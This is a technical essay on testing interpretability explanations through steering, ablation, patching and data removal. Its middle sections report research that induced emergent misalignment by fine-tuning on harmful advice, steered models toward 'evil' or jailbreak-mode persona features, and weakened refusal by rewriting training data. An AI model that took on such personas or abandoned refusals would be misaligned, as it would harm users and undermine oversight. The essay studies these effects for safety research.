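Curves are much cheaper if the model stays frozen. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, measured them for an input intervention and a component intervention together. They asked Llama-3.1-8B yes-or-no questions about whether it would make certain statements, such as one expressing a psychopathic attitude. The input intervention put up to 128 earlier questions in the prompt, each answered as someone with that personality would answer. The component intervention steered the model along a direction for the personality. The combined effect closely followed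 a simple sum:

log-odds of the matching answer = b + a·m + c·N^(1−α)

Here *m* is the steering strength, *N* is the number of examples in the prompt, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. The log-odds is the logarithm of the ratio of the matching answer's probability to the other answer's, so with two possible answers it works like a margin. The fitted model's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting had an average correlation of 0.98 with the observed probabilities.

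The formula can express steering strength as an equivalent number of examples, since both contribute to the same total. It also accounts for sudden flips, because probability follows an S-shaped curve as the log-odds rises, changing quickly around 50% and slowly near either end. Lowering the log-odds from 5 to 4 reduces the probability by about one percentage point, while lowering it from 0.5 to −0.5 reduces it by 24 points and changes the favoured answer. A small intervention near the threshold can therefore look much more important than a larger one far from it.

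Bigelow and colleagues chose behaviours that were rare at first and that examples in the prompt could make almost certain, so other behaviours may not follow such regular curves. The formula also doesn't cover retraining, which can change the effect of steering. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) steered several versions of a model along a direction for refusing requests. The curves were again roughly S-shaped, but the direction had less effect on versions that had been steered towards refusal during training. The drop was smaller, but still present, when the researchers recalculated the direction for the trained model. The curve therefore has to be measured again after retraining.

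### Controls as a yardstick

Each effect can also be compared with that of a matched control. If ablating random heads lowers the margin by 0.1 on average, ablating H lowers it 30 times as much. If removing 40 random reviews lowers the margin by 0.01, removing the suspect reviews also lowers it 30 times as much. The two interventions then have equal effects relative to their controls, although the raw effect of ablating H is ten times as large.

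But a ratio is unreliable when the control's effect is close to zero. With 36 pairs of models and the seed noise assumed earlier, the control's effect of 0.01 has an uncertainty of about plus or minus 0.2, so the ratio could be almost anything. The difference between the two effects is safer to report. The experimenter also has to decide what "the same size" means. Forty random reviews may be much shorter than the suspect ones, and a random head in an early layer may have more influence on the rest of the network than one near the end.

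Bhalla and colleagues used a known range as their yardstick. They were studying preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. This training had made a model use more bold text, emoji, tables and other formatting. They intervened on the training data, the prompts, the internal activity or the reward during training, and scored each method by how much of the increase it prevented:

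recovery = (rate after ordinary preference training − rate with the intervention) / (rate after ordinary preference training − rate before it)

If preference training raised the share of answers with bold text from 10% to 30%, and an intervention lowered it to 15%, the intervention would have reversed 15 of the 20 percentage points, a recovery of 75%. This score puts very different methods on one scale, but it ignores side effects. Many of the methods that targeted one kind of formatting also reduced the others, so two methods with equal recovery could differ a lot in precision. The score also becomes unstable if preference training barely changed the behaviour.

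Testing an intervention where the right answer is known also helps. Rosser and Lee did this for data removal in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 ordinary conversations. This produced emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on harmful answers in one narrow area causes harmful answers in unrelated areas. The model gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. Removing a random half of the data reduced this to 13.9%. Removing the half selected by another language model, which contained 97% of the risky advice, reduced it to zero.

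The researchers then applied similar selection methods to about 25,000 examples of ordinary fine-tuning data. They looked at seven behaviours, including using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid. Removing the top 10% or 25% of examples for each behaviour was mostly no better than removing random ones, with the clear exception of refusing harmful requests. Since the methods had worked on the financial mixture, this was probably because most of the behaviours didn't depend on a small part of the data. Many of them also appeared after fine-tuning on coding problems alone.

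### Deleting, reweighting and rewriting the same examples

The kind of data intervention matters too. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the selected examples fixed and changed only what they did with them. They studied abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They fine-tuned four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on 64,000 examples and used influence functions to rank the examples by their expected effect on abstention.

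The experiment used 1,600 examples, or 2.5% of the data, from each end of the ranking. The original answers in the "helpful" examples should strengthen abstention. In one, a user asks for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the answer is a refusal on the grounds that she is fictional. The "harmful" examples should weaken abstention. In one, a user asks whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know", and the answer is a confident comparison.

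The researchers retrained each model from the same starting point, with the data in the same order, after one of four changes:

- deleting the selected examples;
- doubling their weight in training;
- replacing their answers with statements declining to answer;
- replacing their answers with statements agreeing to help.

They also applied these changes to randomly chosen examples as a control.

Deletion and upweighting had weak, inconsistent effects. Neither reliably did better than the random control, and some effects were the opposite of what the influence scores predicted. Using other weights or selecting 800 or 3,200 examples didn't produce a regular response either. In some cases, changing more examples moved the behaviour further in the wrong direction.

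Rewriting the same examples with statements declining to answer increased abstention, while rewriting them with statements agreeing to help reduced it. Rewriting more examples generally had a larger effect. The table gives the percentage of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained after the first kind of rewriting.

| Model | No change | Random examples rewritten | "Helpful" examples rewritten | "Harmful" examples rewritten |
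|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5 | 47.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0 | 47.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9 | 50.2 | 59.7 | 63.3 |

In the control, rewriting random examples also increased abstention in three of the models. Rewriting examples chosen by influence increased it by 1.9 to 15.6 percentage points more than the control did. The models also became somewhat more likely to decline questions they should have answered.

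A similar experiment on refusing harmful requests gave the same general pattern in OLMo2-7B, though the choice of examples didn't always matter. On one set of harmful requests, the model's safety score was 0.79 with unmodified data, 0.33 when the "helpful" examples were rewritten to agree to help, and 0.35 when random examples were rewritten instead. On another set, the corresponding scores were 0.84, 0.42 and 0.63, so the choice clearly mattered there.

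It would be easy to conclude that rewriting is just a stronger version of deletion. Luo and colleagues warn against this. Deletion and upweighting change only how hard an example pushes the parameters, while rewriting changes the direction of the push. For a prompt *x* with original answer *y* and new answer *ỹ*, the changes to the training gradient are:

reweighting: (α − 1) × ∇ℓ(x, y)

rewriting: ∇ℓ(x, ỹ) − ∇ℓ(x, y)

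Here α is the example's new weight, so α = 0 deletes the example and α = 2 doubles its weight. No value of α produces the first term in the second line. Rewriting an example amounts to deleting it and adding a different one, and the original's influence score does not measure the effect of the addition.

The same distinction applies to the review classifier. Suppose that each corrected label cancels the effect of one remaining mislabelled review. Correcting 40 of the hundred then leaves the net effect of 20 mislabelled reviews and a margin of about 0.5, whereas deleting the 40 leaves 60 and a margin of 1.7. Flipping the average prediction would take 45 corrections or 89 deletions. An engineer trying to fix the classifier should therefore correct the labels. But the larger effect of correction doesn't mean that the 40 reviews contributed more to the original answer than the deletion test suggested.

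For a data clause, deletion is the relevant test of whether the behaviour depended on the selected examples. The weak result doesn't support such dependence, but it doesn't rule out that the examples contributed, because 62,400 others remained. Upweighting tests whether more of the same training would strengthen the behaviour. Rewriting tests whether different answers to the same prompts can change it, so it is closer to steering than to ablation. In three of the four models, the largest increase in abstention came from rewriting the "harmful" examples, whose original answers were supposed to discourage it, so the increase can't be evidence that those answers taught the model to abstain.

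Rewriting does not always work either. Rosser and Lee removed all the bold formatting from their training data, and the retrained model used bold text in as many of its answers as before. They suspect that the model had already learned habits like this in an earlier stage of training and that fine-tuning only brought them out. Luo and colleagues replaced whole answers with explicit statements of the desired behaviour, which is a much stronger intervention than removing the bold from an answer.

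### Steering a persona and training on its documents

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) provides the most complete example of a real disagreement between component and data interventions. According to a leading account of emergent misalignment, models learn about malicious characters during pretraining, and fine-tuning on harmful advice then amplifies the internal directions that represent them. The data clause would be that certain pretraining documents created such a direction, and the component clause would be that the direction produces the misaligned answers.

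The researchers fine-tuned four models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and comparison models on good advice from the same areas. They looked for directions that differed between the two sets of models using sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's internal vectors into a few active features, each with its own direction. For each model, they chose about 30 candidate features whose descriptions suggested either themes such as jailbreaks, manipulation or sarcasm, or safe behaviour that fine-tuning had suppressed.

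They then steered the comparison models along these directions and asked them eight open-ended questions 30 times each. Another language model graded the answers, and an answer counted as misaligned only if it was also coherent. For each feature, the researchers reported the steering strength that produced the most misaligned answers while keeping incoherent answers to 10% or less.

| Model | Misaligned answers with the best feature | Misaligned answers after fine-tuning on harmful advice |
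|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 62% | 25–35% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 35% | 17–28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 23–27% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 16% | 21–27% |

The ranges in the last column cover the three kinds of advice. The 62% came from a feature for requests that push an assistant into an "evil" or uncensored mode. It is the highest result from many features and strengths, and only about a fifth of the candidates produced any misalignment. But the effect does depend on the direction of steering. In the three models with a random control, the selected features averaged 2% to 5% misaligned answers at their best strengths, while random features from the same pool averaged 0.2% or less.

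Steering the misaligned models away from such features often reduced misalignment. In Gemma 2, steering away from one feature for megalomaniacal declarations brought the rate of misaligned answers below 1% for all three kinds of advice. But the features that produced the most misalignment when added did not always reduce it the most when subtracted. Steering Gemma 3 away from its "evil" feature reduced misaligned answers from 35% to 5% in the model trained on medical advice, but only from 25% to 16% in the one trained on legal advice. Adding and subtracting the same feature can therefore lead to different conclusions about its importance, even before anyone retrains a model.

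For the data intervention, the researchers ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated each feature. The top documents often involved villains, domination or abuse, though those for the sarcasm and jailbreak features covered a wider range of topics. For three features, one each from Gemma 3, Gemma 2 and Llama, they filtered the top 50,000 documents down to 1,000. They had a language model write a suitable question for each document and clean up the text while preserving its content and tone. They then fine-tuned the corresponding models on these question-document pairs.

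This did not reliably produce misalignment. The highest rate was 4.6%, in Gemma 3, and 32% of that model's answers were incoherent. A language model then wrote new question-and-answer pairs inspired by the same documents. Training on 1,000 of these pairs raised the rate in Gemma 3 to 10.4%, with fewer than 10% of answers incoherent. Pairs based on one Gemma model's documents also produced misalignment in the other.

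The control used pairs generated in the same way from random documents. After training on these pairs at the same learning rate, Gemma 3 gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time, compared with 10.4% after training on pairs from the selected documents. For Gemma 2, the rates were 3.8% and 6.3%. With results from both models and two learning rates combined, the odds of a misaligned answer were 2.3 times as high with the selected documents (95% interval 1.5 to 3.5). The interval is probably too narrow, because it treats each trained model's repeated answers to eight questions as independent.

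### Why the documents may have failed

Perhaps Vetter and colleagues found the wrong documents. A document can strongly activate a feature without having helped to create it, just as a passage can resemble an output without having influenced it. Luo and colleagues found a similar problem when they selected examples that strongly activated a direction for unanswerable questions. Rewriting these examples to encourage abstention had little effect, possibly because many of the original answers were already abstentions. But Vetter and colleagues' documents had some relevance. Fine-tuning on the unedited top 1,000 documents increased the corresponding feature's activity in 21 of 23 cases, and the synthetic pairs based on selected documents did better than those based on random ones.

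The format is a more serious problem, because web pages are poor examples of how an assistant should answer, and training on them damaged the models. After training on 1,000 selected and cleaned-up documents at the higher learning rate, 73% of Gemma 2's answers were incoherent, so at most about 27% could count as misaligned. The reported misalignment rate was 2.3% of all answers, which is roughly 9% of the coherent ones, compared with about 11% for random documents. In Gemma 3, the rate among coherent answers was higher for the selected documents, at about 7% compared with 3%. These figures are rough, because the answers that remain coherent in a damaged model may be unusual, but they show that the low reported rates are partly due to the models' loss of coherence.

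The successful synthetic pairs don't isolate the effect of format, because the language model also wrote new text. Their advantage could come from the question-and-answer structure, the style of machine-written answers, or more explicit misalignment than in the original pages. Vetter and colleagues suggest testing human-written questions and answers with the same content, which would separate the effect of structure from that of style.

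The web documents were also only a proxy for the data the models were pretrained on, which the developers haven't published. The researchers took them from an open collection that probably has similar content. Even if a villain story had produced strong misalignment in the fine-tuning experiment, nobody would know whether it was in these models' pretraining data.

The steering may have been stronger than anything that fine-tuning does to the same feature. The researchers chose the strength that produced the most misalignment, which may or may not have kept the model within its normal range. The strength values can't be used to judge this because they depend on the scale of each model's internal vectors, and ranged from 2 to 4 for Llama and from 4,500 to 8,000 for Gemma 3. A fairer comparison would raise the feature only by the amount that training on harmful advice raises it. The effect might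 then be smaller, because the "evil" feature ranked only 87th to 120th among the features that such training amplified in Gemma 3. The size of a feature's increase also didn't predict how well steering along it would work.

The most important difference, though, is that the researchers added data, while testing the clause requires removing it. If villain stories created the feature during pretraining, the model already had it before any of these experiments began. Adding another 1,000 stories tests whether they are enough to make the assistant behave like a villain, which is a different claim. To test the original claim, someone would have to pretrain a model without such stories and check whether the feature still formed. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that filtering or adding documents during pretraining would be the direct test, but say they couldn't afford it.

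The failed fine-tuning is weak evidence against the data clause, because this clause doesn't predict that it would succeed. The component clause has better support, mainly from the suppression results, since they concern models that were already giving misaligned answers. The researchers offer one interpretation that fits both sets of results, in which pretraining creates the persona and fine-tuning on harmful advice attaches it to the assistant's role. Synthetic answers may make that connection efficiently, whereas a web page about a villain does little to link the villain to the assistant.

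### Removing data chosen by an internal direction

In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to what a data clause requires. They also started from an internal direction for an "evil" persona, but used it to choose examples from the fine-tuning data, then removed those examples and trained the model again.

Their score is an influence function that estimates how a training example affects the model's activity along the chosen direction, rather than the margin or the loss on a particular answer. The aim is to find examples that promote the persona, not ones that happen to share words with the answer. In one case, the model had recommended violent revenge in an answer that also mentioned privacy and identity checks. Ordinary influence scores pointed to training examples about legal terms and tax relief, while the new scores pointed to ones about oppression,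 conspiracy theories and crime.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets. Half of each dataset was harmless, and the other half contained bad medical advice, insecure code, extreme opinions or mathematical mistakes. Removing the highest-scoring examples made the retrained model less "evil", as graded by another language model, while removing the lowest-scoring ones made it more "evil". Both removals were the same size, so the amount of training can't explain the difference. Training on only the highest-scoring 10% to 20% of examples could produce a more "evil" model than training on the whole mixture.

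The data and component evidence agree here, partly because of the experiment's design. The examples came from the model's actual fine-tuning data, the test removed them, and half of each dataset was harmful by construction, so there was a concentrated source to find. The result supports a claim about which fine-tuning data brought out the persona, but not about where the direction came from. Two versions of the method that need less compute can score the examples before fine-tuning begins, so the model must already have had a usable direction before fine-tuning.

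The simplest of the faster versions ranks examples by how strongly they activate the internal direction, much as Vetter and colleagues ranked web documents. It scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, compared with about 20 minutes for the full method, and often worked nearly as well. But it sometimes failed completely on the dataset of mathematical mistakes. Wrong sums don't resemble evil behavior, even if training on many of them makes a model behave worse. This matters for explanations based on internal directions, because strong activation is a poor guide to the cause when the cause doesn't resemble the effect.

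On less artificial data, the simplest version did best. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on conversations written by volunteers, a small percentage of which were toxic. Training on all of them raised the model's "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 on a scale of 0 to 100, and its instruction-following score from 38 to 67. Training on only the 5% ranked safest gave an "evil" score of 0.8 and the same instruction-following score of 67. Some of the reduction in the "evil" score could come from training on a twentieth of the data, and training on a random 5% would help measure how much. The differences in "evil" scores are also small in absolute terms, so they are weaker evidence than the results from the deliberately mixed datasets.

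## Interventions that put the model in states it never reaches on its own

An intervention can also flip a prediction for a reason unrelated to the explanation. To ablate head H, an experimenter replaces its output with another value, which the later layers process together with everything else the classifier has computed about the review. If no real review produces this combination, the later layers were not trained to handle it. The prediction may change because H's contribution is gone or because the replacement disrupted the later layers.

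An input or internal state is off-distribution if it is unlike any that occur in a model's normal operation. Strong steering can easily produce such internal states. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) note in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that some experiments multiply a feature's activity by as much as 15.

### What each ablation puts in place of the original value

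Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways an ablation can damage a prediction. Deletion removes information about the input that the model was using. Spoofing inserts false information, so the model either treats the input as a different one or combines signals that never occurred together in training. An experimenter who ablates a head usually wants to measure only the effect of deletion.

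Suppose H outputs 6 on reviews that name the brand and 4 on all others, and half of the reviews name it. On the disputed review, the common kinds of ablation would replace the 6 as follows.

| Ablation | Replacement | State it creates |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | H has a value that it never takes |
| Mean | 5 | H has a value halfway between its two usual ones, which it also never takes |
| Resampled | 4 or 6, from a random review | H has a normal value, which may conflict with the rest of this review |
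| Counterfactual | 4, from the same review with another brand name | H has a normal value, and little besides the name conflicts with it |
| Optimal | the constant that does the least damage on average, perhaps 4.4 | H may have a value it never takes, but one that the later layers tolerate well |

Li and Janson introduced the last of these. For a component with value *a*, the optimal constant is:

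a* = the value of *a* that minimises the average over inputs *x* of loss(model on *x* with the component set to *a*, original model on *x*)

There is no formula for the answer, so they start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate components, uses the same procedure for up to 1,000 steps, stopping early if the loss on held-out examples no longer improves.

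Zero, mean, resampled and optimal ablation all use a replacement that doesn't depend on the current input, so they delete the same information. If one of them does more damage than optimal ablation, the excess must come from spoofing. Li and Janson measured this excess in GPT-2 small on the John-and-Mary task. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampled ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. Spoofing therefore accounted for at least two thirds of the typical damage under each of the older methods.

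Resampling did badly even though it only inserts values the component takes on real inputs, because a value from a different input can be a strong, misleading signal. Counterfactual ablation largely avoids this by changing only the relevant detail of the input, and its ranking of components agreed best with optimal ablation's (correlation 0.91). But it needs a suitable altered input for every example, and the replacement value may still carry useful information about the original input.

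The choice of ablation also affects judgements about whole circuits. Li and Janson compared the circuit earlier researchers had found by hand for this task with circuits found by automatic search. With the older ablations, the search found smaller circuits that reproduced the model's behaviour with 84% to 85% less error. With optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less error, so the hand-found circuit looked much better.

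Optimal ablation reduces spoofing but doesn't eliminate it, because any value may carry some information to the later layers. The constant also has to be tuned on many reviews. If an experimenter tuned it on the disputed review alone, the best choice would be 6, H's original value, and the ablation would do nothing. But a constant that works well on average across many reviews could still work poorly for this one.

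### Normal values in abnormal combinations

Grant and colleagues prove that patching can create an off-distribution state even if each number in it occurs naturally. Suppose a layer's activity consists of two numbers, and its natural states fill a disc of radius *r*. Measured from the centre, one input gives the state (r, 0) and another gives (0, r). An experimenter copies the first number from the first run into the second and gets (r, r). That state is √(r² + r²) = r√2 from the centre, about 41% further out than the furthest natural states.

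Many patches would land inside the disc, but some pairs of states produce a patch outside it. The same holds in any number of dimensions, and for every convex region except a box whose sides line up with the axes. In such a box, the range of each number doesn't depend on the values of the others. Activity in a trained network rarely has this property, since numbers that respond to related features tend to rise and fall together.

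The researchers then measured the effect in language models for three common methods:

- adding the average difference between two conditions to the model's activity, which is a form of steering;
- replacing the activity with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it;
- distributed alignment search, or DAS, which learns which directions carry a variable and then patches only those.

For each method, Grant and colleagues calculated the earth mover's (Wasserstein) distance between the altered states and natural ones. As a baseline, they compared natural states with other natural states. The distance exceeded the baseline for all three methods, including those that changed the model's behaviour in the intended way. They stress that this doesn't invalidate the methods, because departing from natural states can be harmless.

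Whether a departure from the model's normal states matters depends on the claim being tested. A departure is harmless to a claim about a layer's output if it doesn't change the result of the next step. If that step multiplies a state *h* by a matrix W, and the departure *v* satisfies Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh, and nothing downstream changes. Similarly, if later layers use only the sign of a number, changing it from 3 to 1 has no effect, even if 1 never normally occurs alongside the other values. But *v* could still mislead someone studying the individual connections inside W, because their contributions change and cancel only in the total.

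### A flip through a hidden pathway

Grant and colleagues also construct a small network in which an intervention appears to confirm an explanation for the wrong reason. The network receives four numbers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and calculates three units:

unit 1 = max(0, 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)

unit 2 = max(0, b − 0.5)

unit 3 = max(0, a + b − c − d)

The score is the sum of the units, and the network outputs "A" if the score is above zero. Class A has two natural states, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0). Class B has (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The experimenter subtracts the average B state from the average A state, which gives (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adds this shift to each B state.

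| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A state | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A state | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B state, shifted | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B state, shifted | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both B states flip to "A", but the first flips only because of unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input. This is called a hidden pathway. The first flip shows that the network can produce "A" through unit 3, but it doesn't explain how the network recognises an ordinary A, so it isn't good evidence that the experiment found the direction that separates the classes.

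When Grant and colleagues move the shifted state to the nearest mixture of natural A states, the flip disappears, and they take this as confirmation that the departure from natural states caused the flip. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the nearest mixture, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), is the average of the two A states and also scores 0. The same check would therefore reject the second flip, even though that flip used a unit that real A states use. The mixture also illustrates the risk of mean ablation, since the average of two states from one class can produce the other class's answer.

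A hidden pathway may also have no visible effect until the context changes. In an extended version of the network, a number from elsewhere in the model helps to decide between "A" and a third answer, "C". After the shift, the first B state gives "A" when this number is below 0.75 and "C" when it is above 0.75, although no natural state gives "C" unless the number is above 1. An experimenter who tested only values below 0.75 would conclude that the intervention had cleanly turned B into A.

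To reduce such risks, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to the training of DAS. For each patched state *ĥ*, they average natural states that have the values the patch is supposed to produce. With *t* as that average, the penalty is:

½‖ĥ − t‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, t)

A penalty can keep patched states close to natural states, meaning those the model reaches on its own. The penalty falls as the patched state gets closer to the average natural state and points in the same direction. In a seven-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced the distance from natural states without reducing the accuracy of the interventions. In a synthetic task, a version applied only to the causally relevant directions lowered the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and the directions it found also worked better on classes left out of training.

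The penalty discourages all departures, including harmless ones, and a small departure can still activate a hidden pathway. The researchers acknowledge that they have no general method for identifying harmful departures. The penalty also requires natural examples with known values of the variable, and it does not help with a plain ablation, which has no learned directions to adjust. The synthetic results come from very simple networks.

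### The wrong direction with the right effect

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a more specific way for patching to mislead. Their smallest example is a network that copies its input, *x*, to its output. It turns *x* into three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and calculates the output as:

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The third number carries the signal from the input to the output. The first also tracks the input but doesn't affect the output, so it is disconnected. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so it is dormant.

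Suppose that we patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), which mixes the disconnected and dormant numbers:

1. The hidden states are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1).
2. Their dot products with *v* are 5/√2 and 1/√2, a difference of 4/√2.
3. Adding (4/√2)v = (2, 2, 0) to the second state gives (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5.

Patching the third number alone also gives 5. The output therefore makes *v* look like the direction that carries the input, even though the signal never passed through it. The patch picked up the difference between the inputs in the disconnected number and wrote it partly into the dormant one.

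Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small. In the John-and-Mary task, the model has to track whether the repeated name came first or second. They used DAS to find a direction for that position in the eighth layer's MLP, a block of neurons that earlier work had found unimportant for the task, and in the residual stream, the running sum to which every layer adds its output. They then patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names, trying to make the model give the wrong name.

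| What they patched | Reduction in margin | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The matrix that maps the MLP's 3,072 neurons to its output produces only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in the neuron space are disconnected, meaning that changes along them don't affect the output. Removing the disconnected part of the MLP direction eliminated most of the direction's effect. In the residual stream, the researchers counted a direction as disconnected if the name movers, the heads that copy the answer, didn't read it. Removing the disconnected part there made little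 difference.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that these directions simply reflect how a network distributes information, and that a sound explanation will often involve disconnected directions because natural activity varies along them too.

They also argue that the test can reject the correct answer. In the copying network, the third number corresponds to the direction (0, 0, 1). Its connected part is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and they calculate that patching along that part from 5 into 1 gives only 1.8.

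This calculation uses the connected part at its reduced length, but Makelov and colleagues patch along directions of length one. If we rescale the connected part to length one, the patched state is (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, so the correct direction passes. The misleading direction passes too, because the network has a single output and every direction that affects it has the same connected part, apart from its length. We therefore can't use the copying network to tell whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction between the two directions in this network artificial, since rotating the hidden numbers would exchange the directions' roles.

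The dispute over GPT-2 is more informative. Wu and colleagues reproduced the main results, in which interventions flipped about 4% of predictions in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream. They regard 4% as a failure to find any structure, and point out that a large percentage reduction in margin can mean very little. If the model favours one name by 50.5% to 49.5%, lowering the first figure to 50.25% halves the margin without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had defended using the margin because several components often contribute to the same task, and three components with an effect this size would together flip the answer.

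Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues changed a model's answers to factual questions. Each direction was fitted to a single pair of facts, so it may do nothing more general than produce the second answer. In the John-and-Mary task, by contrast, Makelov and colleagues tested the direction on names and sentences that were not in the DAS training data.

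The result for the whole MLP is probably the most useful one for a component clause, because it doesn't depend on how anyone defines a disconnected direction. Replacing all the MLP's activity with what it naturally produces on the other sentence moved the margin slightly the wrong way. Makelov and colleagues think it unlikely that the MLP contains two real signals that normally cancel, because they found an even more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which contain no learned information about names. An experimenter who finds a promising direction in a component should therefore patch the whole component as well.

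### Missing words and grey pixels

Deleting the brand name from the review could leave "I bought a phone from and it broke". If the classifier's answer changes, the cause may be the missing name or the ungrammatical sentence. Replacing the name with another brand keeps the sentence grammatical, but the new brand's reputation may also affect the answer.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, show how large this effect can be for images. Their classifier correctly labelled 76.68% of test photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained new classifiers from scratch on images altered in the same way, and these reached 63.53%. The altered images therefore still contained most of the information needed to recognise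 the objects, and the original classifier failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

ROAR (remove and retrain) evaluates methods that rank pixels by importance. The experimenter removes the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image, retrains the model, and checks whether accuracy falls further than after removing random pixels. In an artificial problem with 4 informative features out of 16, the researchers deliberately ranked the useless features highest. Without retraining, removing the useless features quickly reduced accuracy, as if the ranking had been good. With retraining, accuracy stayed steady until they began removing informative features.

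But ROAR evaluates a different model from the one that made the original predictions, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. A classifier retrained on the remaining pixels may learn to use details that the original ignored. Accuracy can also stay high because other pixels contain the same information, so the researchers remove pixels in stages and look for a sudden drop. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in the scores. ROAR can compare explanation methods across a dataset, but it can't establish what a particular classifier used in an image.

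*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) questions the usual reason for retraining. If removing a word lowers a trained model's confidence, the removal caused the drop. Asking how the model would have responded if it had been trained on such inputs is asking about a different model.

They object to unnatural inputs for a different reason. People expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, but the model's response to something absent from the data depends heavily on its random starting values and its designers' choices. Suppose a model learns to classify the sentiment of single words, and an experimenter explains its predictions by replacing each word with a mask symbol. Every explanation then compares the word's score with the mask's score. If the mask never appeared in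 the training data for this task, the mask's score is largely arbitrary.

Their remedy is to train the model on incomplete inputs from the start. For every training example, they add a copy with the same label that keeps only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words, chosen at random. Across six text datasets, this reduced accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points. The experimenter can then test the same model that made the prediction by deleting words from its inputs. But developers have to train the model this way before it makes the prediction, because retraining an existing classifier would again produce a different model.

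Steerling-8B has a similar property because Madsen and colleagues trained it as a diffusion language model, which learns to reconstruct passages in which a mask has replaced some of the words. In the standard form of this training, the share of masked words varies from none to all. Masking a word therefore gives the model a familiar kind of input, which makes the mask a much better baseline than an arbitrary symbol. However, the model may rarely have seen a particular pattern of masked words, and masking a brand name tests the effect of removing it, not of replacing it with another brand.

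An unnatural input can also distort a search for components. Causal tracing often uses random noise to disrupt words such as "Eiffel Tower", then looks for the parts of the network that bring back "Paris". Li and Janson replaced the noise with an optimal constant in GPT-2 XL. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last word then recovered 42.6% of the lost probability. With noise, no group of five attention layers recovered more than 20.2%. For groups centred on layers 15 to 23, average recovery was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. The noise had therefore understated the importance of layers 30 to 34 and exaggerated that of the middle layers.

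### Natural states in a different model

Retraining without the 40 mislabelled reviews largely avoids these problems. The experimenter runs the new classifier on the original review without interfering, so the classifier produces all of its internal states by itself. The experimenter doesn't have to choose a replacement value and can't activate a hidden pathway by inserting one.

An exception can arise if the removal makes the disputed review itself unfamiliar. If an experimenter removed every review of the brand, including the correctly labelled ones, the brand name would be new to the retrained classifier, and its response to the disputed review could be as arbitrary as the response to an untrained mask. Removing only the 40 reviews avoids this if enough other reviews mention the brand.

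The main problem is still that the new classifier may differ from the original in ways unrelated to the link between the 40 reviews and H, such as how much the word "broke" affects its prediction. Averaging over seeds cancels out random differences, but not systematic ones that the removal causes elsewhere in the network.

No one kind of test is always the most trustworthy. Ablation acts on the model that made the prediction, but if the experimenter sets H to a value it never takes, the flip may reflect the later layers' reaction to that value more than H's original role. Retrained models run normally, but their predictions can't establish which head produced the original model's prediction. Replacing one brand name with another may keep both the model and its states normal, which makes it the cleanest of the three tests in this example. But it can't distinguish H from other routes between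 the name and the answer, and it provides no evidence about where H's reaction came from.

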